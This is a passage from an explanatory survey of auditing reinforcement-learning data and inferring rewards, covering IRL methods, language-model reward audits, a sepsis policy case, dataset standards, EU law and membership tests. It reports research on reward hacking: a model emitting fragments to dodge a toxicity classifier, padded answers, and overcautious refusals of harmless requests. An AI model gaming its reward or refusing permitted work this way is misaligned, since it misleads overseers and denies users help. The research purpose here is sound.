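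Kim and colleagues start from the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the observed behavior is optimal. They relax this definition to let each demonstrator fall short of optimal by up to ε, and keep only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They then choose the reward in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse baseline policy. This rules out constant rewards.

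The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better. The comparison method, maximum-entropy IRL, fits one reward to all the data with a softmax-type model:

| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| each knows one more shortcut than the last | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
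| each knows a different single shortcut | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Another experiment used a language model trained on arithmetic solutions from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. The inferred scores should rank a correct solution above one with a single mistake. The feasible-set method did so in 70% of cases on average and maximum entropy in 32%, below the 50% expected from a constant score.

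The method needs a value of ε for each demonstrator, which the log does not contain. If ε is too small, the analyst may rule out the true reward, and if it is too large, almost any reward fits. When the values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, which requires an independent way to recognize a good result.

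The method also assumes that all the demonstrators share a goal. In the warehouse, the controller always took the outer aisle and the operator the center aisle. A reward that is acceptable for both can differ between the aisles by at most ε, so the analyst would conclude that neither cared about the route, although both did. A constant reward is acceptable for everyone, so the analyst cannot detect the conflict by checking whether the set of acceptable rewards is empty.

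Fitting one softmax model to the pooled runs produces a different error. The 960-to-40 split gives β × (difference in Q) = log 24 ≈ 3.18, which implies a single driver who prefers the outer aisle and occasionally makes a mistake. A column recording who drove each run would fix both errors.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of returning a set of acceptable ones. It starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on the observed behavior. If many different rewards remain plausible after the update, the analyst knows not to trust a single estimate.

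Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied this to language models. They used reinforcement learning to make a model less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that objective from the model's outputs. For each prompt, they collected a short completion from the original model and one from the trained model, and treated the second as preferred. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's own internal representation of the text:

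P(trained model's completion preferred) = σ(α × weights · (difference in features))

The audit fixed α in advance, and α plays the role of β, so doubling α and halving all the weights would give the same probabilities. The audit therefore assumes a level of consistency in the preferences and does not measure their absolute strength.

The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When Bou and colleagues repeated the experiment with helpfulness as the objective, both figures were about 73%.

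The variance of the inferred reward helped identify inputs on which that reward was unreliable. When irrelevant keywords were inserted into some prompts, the variance separated the affected outputs from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58.

Bou and colleagues also used the inferred reward to train the original model. They had split the data into five rounds and started each round from the previous round's result. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did.

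The paper presents the narrowing of the distribution over these rounds as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, but this is true only within the family of rewards it allows, which are linear in a fixed set of features. Five rounds gave a much narrower distribution than one, but accuracy on pairs was almost the same (75.2% and 76.0%). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in batches, so if both versions used the same data, the extra narrowing comes from the approximation, not from better evidence.

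### IR³

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning, but try to identify which parts of the reward the model is exploiting. As in DPO, they treat the trained model as a KL-constrained policy with the original model as its reference. The ratio of a response's probabilities under the two models then determines how its reward compares with that of other responses to the same prompt.

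Beigi and colleagues estimate this ratio by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a group of five, the other four of which come from the original model. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the network's score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active for any one response. Finally, they flag the features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known examples of reward hacking.

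They tested the first step on Llama-2-7B, using five published reward models in turn as the true objective. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both rewards gave the same ordering for 84% to 88% of pairs. These measures don't depend on scale, so they would not reveal errors in preference strength. Models trained on the inferred rewards performed nearly as well as the originals, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

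In a model that had learned to write overly long answers, 22 features were flagged as suspicious. They fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In a model that had become too cautious, 19 were flagged, including stock refusals and hedging. The flagged features detected hacked responses with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward model's own score. Training with a penalty on these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

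The flagging step needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what it looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the step's use against unexpected kinds of hacking.

In both audits, the researchers inferred what changed between two models, so any preference the original and trained models share cancels out. They also knew the true objective and could check their answer against it. Someone auditing a model whose objective is unknown can still test whether the inferred reward predicts the model's outputs, but many different rewards may pass that test.

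### Questions for the log and questions for people

A log can show which available actions an actor chose more often, whether this changed on a certain date, and whether two labeled sources behaved differently. It can also provide evidence against a stated objective. If a company says its controller minimized delivery time, but the log contains a faster available route that the controller never took, either the statement is incomplete or the controller was poorly designed.

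The log cannot show which of several possible objectives is correct, or whether an actor avoided an action, was forbidden to take it or did not know about it. Design documents, operating rules, incentive schemes, and records of deleted runs and of what the actor could see can help answer these questions. Measuring the strength of a preference requires a known trade-off, such as a change in pay, or an answer from the person concerned.

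The programmer could explain that the warehouse controller takes the outer aisle because of people, which no number of additional runs would reveal. Programmers can misremember or misstate their reasons, so it is worth checking the explanation by writing it as a reward function and computing its shortfall, if the log contains the necessary variables. The warehouse log does not, so the analyst would need another record of where people were during the runs.

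## Auditing a dataset before training on it

A record of where people were, and the programmer's reasons for the controller's route, are easiest to get soon after the recording. An audit asks for them before anyone trains a policy for use, then checks the data itself. The cheapest steps come first:

| Step | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish who acted and why | mixed sources, conflicting goals, facts that the actors knew and the log omits | reasons that nobody wrote down or remembers |
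| 2. Recompute rewards from their definition | wrong or outdated labels | a definition that leaves out something important |
| 3. Check stopping and filtering rules | cut-off runs marked as finished, deleted failures | runs that nobody counted |
| 4. Map coverage by state and subgroup | actions that are rare or absent where they matter | hidden causes of both action and outcome |
| 5. Compare with behavior cloning and random policies | rewards that add nothing, evaluations that favor nonsense | errors that affect every estimate equally |
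| 6. Train with wrong rewards | behavior that comes from the log and not from the labels | whether the real labels express the right goal |
| 7. Have domain experts read trajectories | implausible actions and outcomes | faults outside the chosen cases |

Steps 1 to 4 need only the log and the people who know its history. Steps 5 to 7 also need trial policies, which nobody should deploy.

### Drivers, labels and missing runs

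Asking who drove each warehouse run shows that the controller made all 960 outer-aisle runs and the operator made all 40 center-aisle runs. Any difference between the aisles could therefore also be a difference between the drivers. Interviews would reveal the drivers' different goals and what the operator could see.

Recomputing the rewards finds no errors. Of the log's 3,940 steps, 2,950 are labeled −1 and 990 are labeled +10, as the reward definition specifies. Checking the definition itself requires comparing the log with another record. Suppose the packing desk's damage reports list 8 of the 40 center-aisle boxes as broken. If a broken box is worth nothing, the center aisle's average return falls from 8 to 6.2.

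The run lengths show that runs were cut off after six steps. There are 40 runs of two steps, 950 of four and 10 of six, and only the six-step runs end without unloading. An algorithm that treats those ten as finished gives each a return of −4.69. If it adds the estimated value of the last state, which is 6.2 before discounting, the return rises to −1.39. That estimate comes from runs in which the aisle was clear, so it is probably too high for a robot stuck behind a pallet.

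Deleted runs leave no trace in the log, so an auditor needs a separate count to find them. If the dispatch system issued 1,040 run numbers and the log holds 1,000 runs, the auditor can ask about the other 40 and learn that they ended in emergency stops.

Filtering by return also changes whose behavior the log contains. The top tenth of the warehouse log consists of all 40 center-aisle runs and 60 outer-aisle runs, so a policy cloned from it takes the center aisle 40% of the time instead of 4%. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026), which describes an open-source library for sharing reinforcement learning datasets, reports tests of this kind of filter. Cloning only the top tenth of trajectories scored lower than cloning all of them on 14 of 21 navigation and manipulation datasets. On human demonstrations of turning a pen with a robot hand, the score fell from 56.9 to 17.5.

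### How a cutoff taught a model to expect early discharge

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a published sepsis policy from its released code and found a harmful stopping rule. The data covered at most 20 four-hour steps per patient. Many patients were still in intensive care at step 20, and the code gave each of them an extra final transition, to survival or to death within 90 days. The resulting dataset treated all of these patients as leaving intensive care at that moment.

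The model fitted to this data predicts what happens next using only the patient's state and treatment, not the time step, so it cannot learn that every remaining stay ends at step 20. It matches the overall number of endings by predicting too many at earlier steps, including for patients in critical condition.

Ji and colleagues exposed the problem by simulating the clinicians' policy in the model. If the model were accurate, the simulated stays should have been about as long as the recorded ones, but short stays were much more common in the simulation. Comparing only the average lengths could have missed the mismatch, so an auditor should compare the whole distributions.

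The same code also excluded patients who had received vasopressors, stopped receiving them at the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours. This was sensible because doctors had probably moved these patients to comfort care. But the rule depends on the patient's death, so it can make treatments look safer than they were. A record of how many patients the rule removed, and which treatments they had received, would let others check for this bias.

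### Coverage where the decision matters

Counting the warehouse robot's actions state by state confirms that it never turns into the loading bay. At the north end of the outer aisle, it drives on 950 times and waits 50 times.

Breaking the counts down by time of day could reveal another gap. Suppose the robot made 100 runs in each hour of a ten-hour shift, and the operator drove only in the last hour. The center aisle then accounts for 40% of the runs in that hour and none of the runs in the other nine. If the aisle is busier in the morning, the log contains no evidence about driving through it during those busier hours.

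The sepsis policy shows that an algorithm that ignores such counts can recommend a rarely used treatment. Ji and colleagues examined one patient state that occurred 632 times in the training data. The most common treatment was a small dose of fluid and no vasopressor, which clinicians chose 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The learned policy instead recommended a large dose of fluid with a vasopressor, which clinicians had chosen only 6 times. All 6 of those patients survived.

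A survival rate of 6 out of 6 looks better than 148 out of 161, or 92%. But if the rare treatment also had a true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The original code discarded treatments with fewer than five examples in a state, so it narrowly kept the rare treatment.

The pattern was common. In the 100 states where clinicians chose the policy's recommended treatment least often, the log contained an average of 6.4 examples of that treatment per state and 154.5 of the usual one. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states made up 26.2% of the training data.

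### Trial policies

Comparing simple policies can expose a problem even when nobody knows its cause. Here are estimated returns for the warehouse, calculated from the average logged return in each aisle:

| Policy | Log as supplied | With the 40 deleted runs restored |
|---|---|---|
| behavior cloning | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| coin flip between the aisles | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| always the outer aisle | 4.5 | 4.5 |
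| always the center aisle | 8.0 | 3.5 |

In the log as supplied, a coin flip outperforms the company's programmed controller. This result should prompt an auditor to check for missing failures or an undesirable outcome that the labels omit. Both problems are present here. Restoring the deleted runs makes the coin flip worse than cloning, but the labels still don't account for people, and the second column doesn't show this omission. The supplied log also gives the center aisle estimate an effective sample size of only 40.

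An auditor should try several algorithms, because one failure says little about the data. Younis and colleagues report these scores, where AWAC is an algorithm that clones logged actions with extra weight on those of high estimated value:

| Dataset | Behavior cloning | TD3+BC | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, simple | 83.4 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| large ant maze, play | 20.0 | 32.7 | 86.7 | 20.7 | 29.0 |
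| pen, human demonstrations | 56.9 | 0.4 | 77.3 | 35.4 | 64.0 |
| hammer, expert | 131.5 | 102.5 | 132.6 | 0.3 | 133.4 |

On the Hopper data, no algorithm gains much from using the reward. In the ant maze, AWAC scores more than four times as high as cloning, while CQL scores hardly better than cloning. Someone who tried only CQL might have concluded that cloning could extract everything useful from the maze data. The scores are averages over three training runs, using the version of each policy that performed best in the simulator.

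The wrong-reward test described earlier shows that errors in the reward labels would change the warehouse robot's route. With the true labels, the KL-constrained policy at τ = 1 sends the robot through the center aisle 58% of the time. With all labels set to zero, the figure is 4%, the same as in the log, and with reversed labels it is 0.1%.

Without a simulator, an auditor cannot measure how well these policies perform, but can still compare the actions they choose in logged states. Where the policies agree, better labels are unlikely to change the behavior, and the auditor has to judge whether the logged behavior itself is acceptable.

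### Reading trajectories with experts

Experts cannot read thousands of trajectories, so someone has to choose a subset for them. Ji and colleagues looked for states where the learned policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and for patients whose predicted outcome was much better than the real one. For each chosen patient, they simulated five possible courses under the policy and compared them with the actual course and the doctors' notes.

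One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had nearly stopped giving her fluids, and later used diuretics to remove fluid. The policy recommended restarting both fluids and vasopressors, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and monitor them for a while before discharging them from intensive care.

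Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died. All five simulations predicted that he would survive with limited fluids and vasopressors, neither of which treats cancer. The notes also show that he, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort over further aggressive treatment, but the reward depended only on survival.

Because two patients are weak evidence, Ji and colleagues looked for the same oddities across the whole dataset. Among patients who left intensive care and survived, 4.9% of the recorded ones had a vasopressor in their last step, compared with 52.8% of the simulated ones. The way doses are recorded may be partly responsible. Each four-hour step stores the highest dose given during it, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step appears to have left while still on it.

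The method needs a fitted model as well as a policy. Its selection rules favor surprising cases, so neither rule will select cases where the policy repeats a bad habit of the doctors. Ji and colleagues also did not show that fixing the faults led to a better policy.

In the warehouse, a supervisor would need to see only a few runs. The trial policy chooses different actions from the controller at the shelf, so the auditor could show the supervisor some center-aisle runs and ask what is odd about them. Someone who works there might notice that the robot never stops for anyone.

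### What a dataset record should hold

Much of this work would be unnecessary if datasets came with better records. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which answer standard questions about why and how a dataset was made. Reward reports, proposed in 2022, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning systems. They document what a system optimizes and why, and developers update them as the system changes.

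Minari, which the nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains, stores part of this information in a form that software can read. It hosts 338 datasets with about 55 million steps. The table compares its standard fields, as listed in the Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, with what the warehouse audit needed:

| Needed for the audit | Standard field in Minari |
|---|---|
| who drove each run | one algorithm name for the whole dataset; creators can add details for each run |
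| what the driver could see | none |
| how to compute the reward | none of its own; a linked program or a simulator's specification may contain it |
| whether a run finished or was cut off | separate flags at every step |
| how many runs someone deleted, and why | none |

Only the dataset's name, number of episodes and number of steps are required. The software counts the episodes itself, so after the safety team's deletions it would report 1,000 runs and not show that there had been more.

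Minari is most useful for simulated data, because it can store the simulator's settings, the random seeds, the required software versions and any wrappers, which are small programs that change how the simulator behaves. Another researcher can then rebuild the simulator and regenerate the same data. Younis and colleagues point out that a different time limit or a missing wrapper is enough to make scores incomparable, and that the recorded steps alone would not reveal the difference. The original D4RL datasets came without these settings, so nobody can regenerate them exactly.

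A short label cannot replace such a record. D4RL and Minari each have a HalfCheetah dataset called "medium". Behavior cloning scored 36.1 on D4RL's version and 95.2 on Minari's, even though a score of 100 requires a higher return in Minari.

Nobody can regenerate a hospital's records or the warehouse runs from a seed. For logs like these, the audit record should include the reward formula with its version and raw measurements, each behavior policy with its dates and goals, the information and rules the actors had, the cutoff rule, and the number of deleted runs with the reasons for deleting them. If a behavior policy was random, the record should also include its action probabilities.

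### What EU law requires

For some systems, records of this kind will become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must have suitable practices for:

- design choices, the collection and origin of the data, and the original purpose of collecting any personal data
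- preparation, such as labeling, cleaning and combining data
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- the availability, quantity and suitability of the data
- finding and reducing biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them

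The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system.

Article 10 does not mention rewards or behavior policies, but the duty would plausibly include documenting the assumptions about what a reward label measures. The clause about outputs that influence future inputs fits systems that retrain on their own logs, such as the news recommender. The meaning of "complete" is less clear for a log of decisions, since no hospital has records of every treatment for every kind of patient.

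These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Developers also lack detailed guidance, because by October 2026 the European standards bodies had finished only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

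### Scoring a log without training a policy

A company with many logs may want a quick way to choose which ones to audit or use. Trajectory quality (TQ) and state-action coverage (SACo), described earlier, are two such scores. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed another pair. The first estimates how much room for improvement there is:

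estimated improvement = (highest return − average return) / average return

The formula requires positive returns, so an analyst first subtracts the lowest possible or observed return from each one. For the warehouse log, the score is (12.69 − 9.31)/9.31 = 0.36. Restoring the 40 emergency-stop runs raises it to 0.40, because those runs lower the average without changing the maximum. The score therefore rises when the log includes evidence that the apparently better aisle is dangerous.

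Their other score measures how much the logged actions vary. A neural network predicts a bell curve of likely actions for each state, and the score is the average width of these curves. A wide curve can mean that the behavior policy explored, but combined data from two drivers with different fixed habits would also produce one.

Swazinna and colleagues compared both scores with published results on 28 datasets and found the scores useful for choosing between logs. They also measured how much of each variable's possible range the data spanned, but this did not correlate with exploration or performance. A log can contain the lowest and highest value of every variable and still miss most of the combinations in between.

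The Bellman–Wasserstein distance, which *Expert or not?* introduced in 2025, combines estimated values with a comparison to random actions. An analyst first trains a value function for the behavior policy, then pairs each logged action *a* with random actions *a′* for the same state, at a cost of

Q(s, a′) − (distance between a and a′)²

The score is roughly the lowest average cost of any such pairing, though the exact version adds a term that makes it easier to compute. A higher score is supposed to mean better data. Computing it takes about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

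The paper compares the score with the average performance of seven algorithms, including behavior cloning, on the five standard D4RL datasets for each simulated body. Its published figures give these correlations:

| Body | Bellman–Wasserstein distance | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The new score does slightly better than averaging the reward column, but the comparison covers only five datasets, and the random one is so much worse than the others that it inflates the correlations. Without it, the correlations for Hopper fall to 0.72 and 0.60.

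The formula also suggests that the score mostly measures estimated value. HalfCheetah's actions have six components between −1 and 1, so the squared distance between two actions is at most 24, but the scores for its better datasets exceed 1,000. Because the value function learns from the reward labels, a log with high but misleading labels would score well.

### Detecting which data a model learned from

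Researchers also use "auditing" for a different task, which is finding out whether someone trained a model on a particular dataset. A company might suspect that a competitor has used its data without permission. Du, Chen and colleagues, in *ORL-Auditor*, developed a test for offline RL that needs only the dataset and the ability to ask the suspect model for actions:

1. The auditor trains several "shadow" models on the dataset, with different random starting points, and a value function that estimates the return of any action.
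2. For each logged trajectory, the auditor asks every shadow model and the suspect what they would do in each state. The value function turns each model's answers into a sequence of estimated returns.
3. The auditor averages the shadow models' sequences and measures how far each model's sequence is from that average. If the suspect's distance is an outlier, the auditor concludes that the model did not learn from the trajectory. Otherwise, the auditor concludes that it did.

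On three simulated tasks, the test was more than 95% accurate, with a false positive rate below 2.88%. Nine shadow models were enough for over 90% accuracy. Earlier membership tests, which need new data from the environment to work properly, were right only 45% to 50% of the time. Adding slight noise to the suspect model's actions barely affected the new test. Stronger noise made detection harder but also made the suspect model perform worse.

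The result is weaker evidence when different logs contain similar behavior, because the test counts the lack of a difference as proof that a log was used. A competitor whose own controller also avoids the center aisle could train a robot on its own data that behaves just like one trained on the warehouse log. In the experiments, the models that had not used the log were trained on data from other policies, which makes them easier to distinguish.

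Later work covers language models that learn from prompts with checkable answers. These models write their own responses during training, so there is no logged answer to look for. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model before and after training, checking for changes in how often it solves a prompt and in how it responds. This method distinguished training prompts from others with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. It worked less well on prompts the original model could already solve, because training had changed little there. It requires access to both versions of the model.

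If an audit finds bad trajectories after training, the safest remedy is to remove them and retrain. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method. It lowers the model's value estimates on the unwanted trajectories while raising them on the rest, then trains the model to match its original values on the remaining data. This took about 1.5% of the time needed for retraining and removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories, as judged by a faster variant of ORL-Auditor. Average returns differed from those of retrained models by 0.9% to 2.2%.

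This method defines forgetting as doing worse in the states of the removed trajectories, but retraining without those trajectories would not always make the policy worse there. For example, the warehouse log has 950 identical outer-aisle runs, so retraining without one of them would leave the policy almost unchanged, and no test of the policy could show whether that run had been in the data. Gong and colleagues also say it is uncertain whether approximate removal satisfies laws that give people the right to have their data erased.

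Removing bad trajectories requires knowing which ones are bad, and statistical checks can miss behavior that someone deliberately planted in a log. Removal also filters the dataset, as the safety team's deletion of the emergency stops did, so the dataset's record should include how many trajectories were removed and why.
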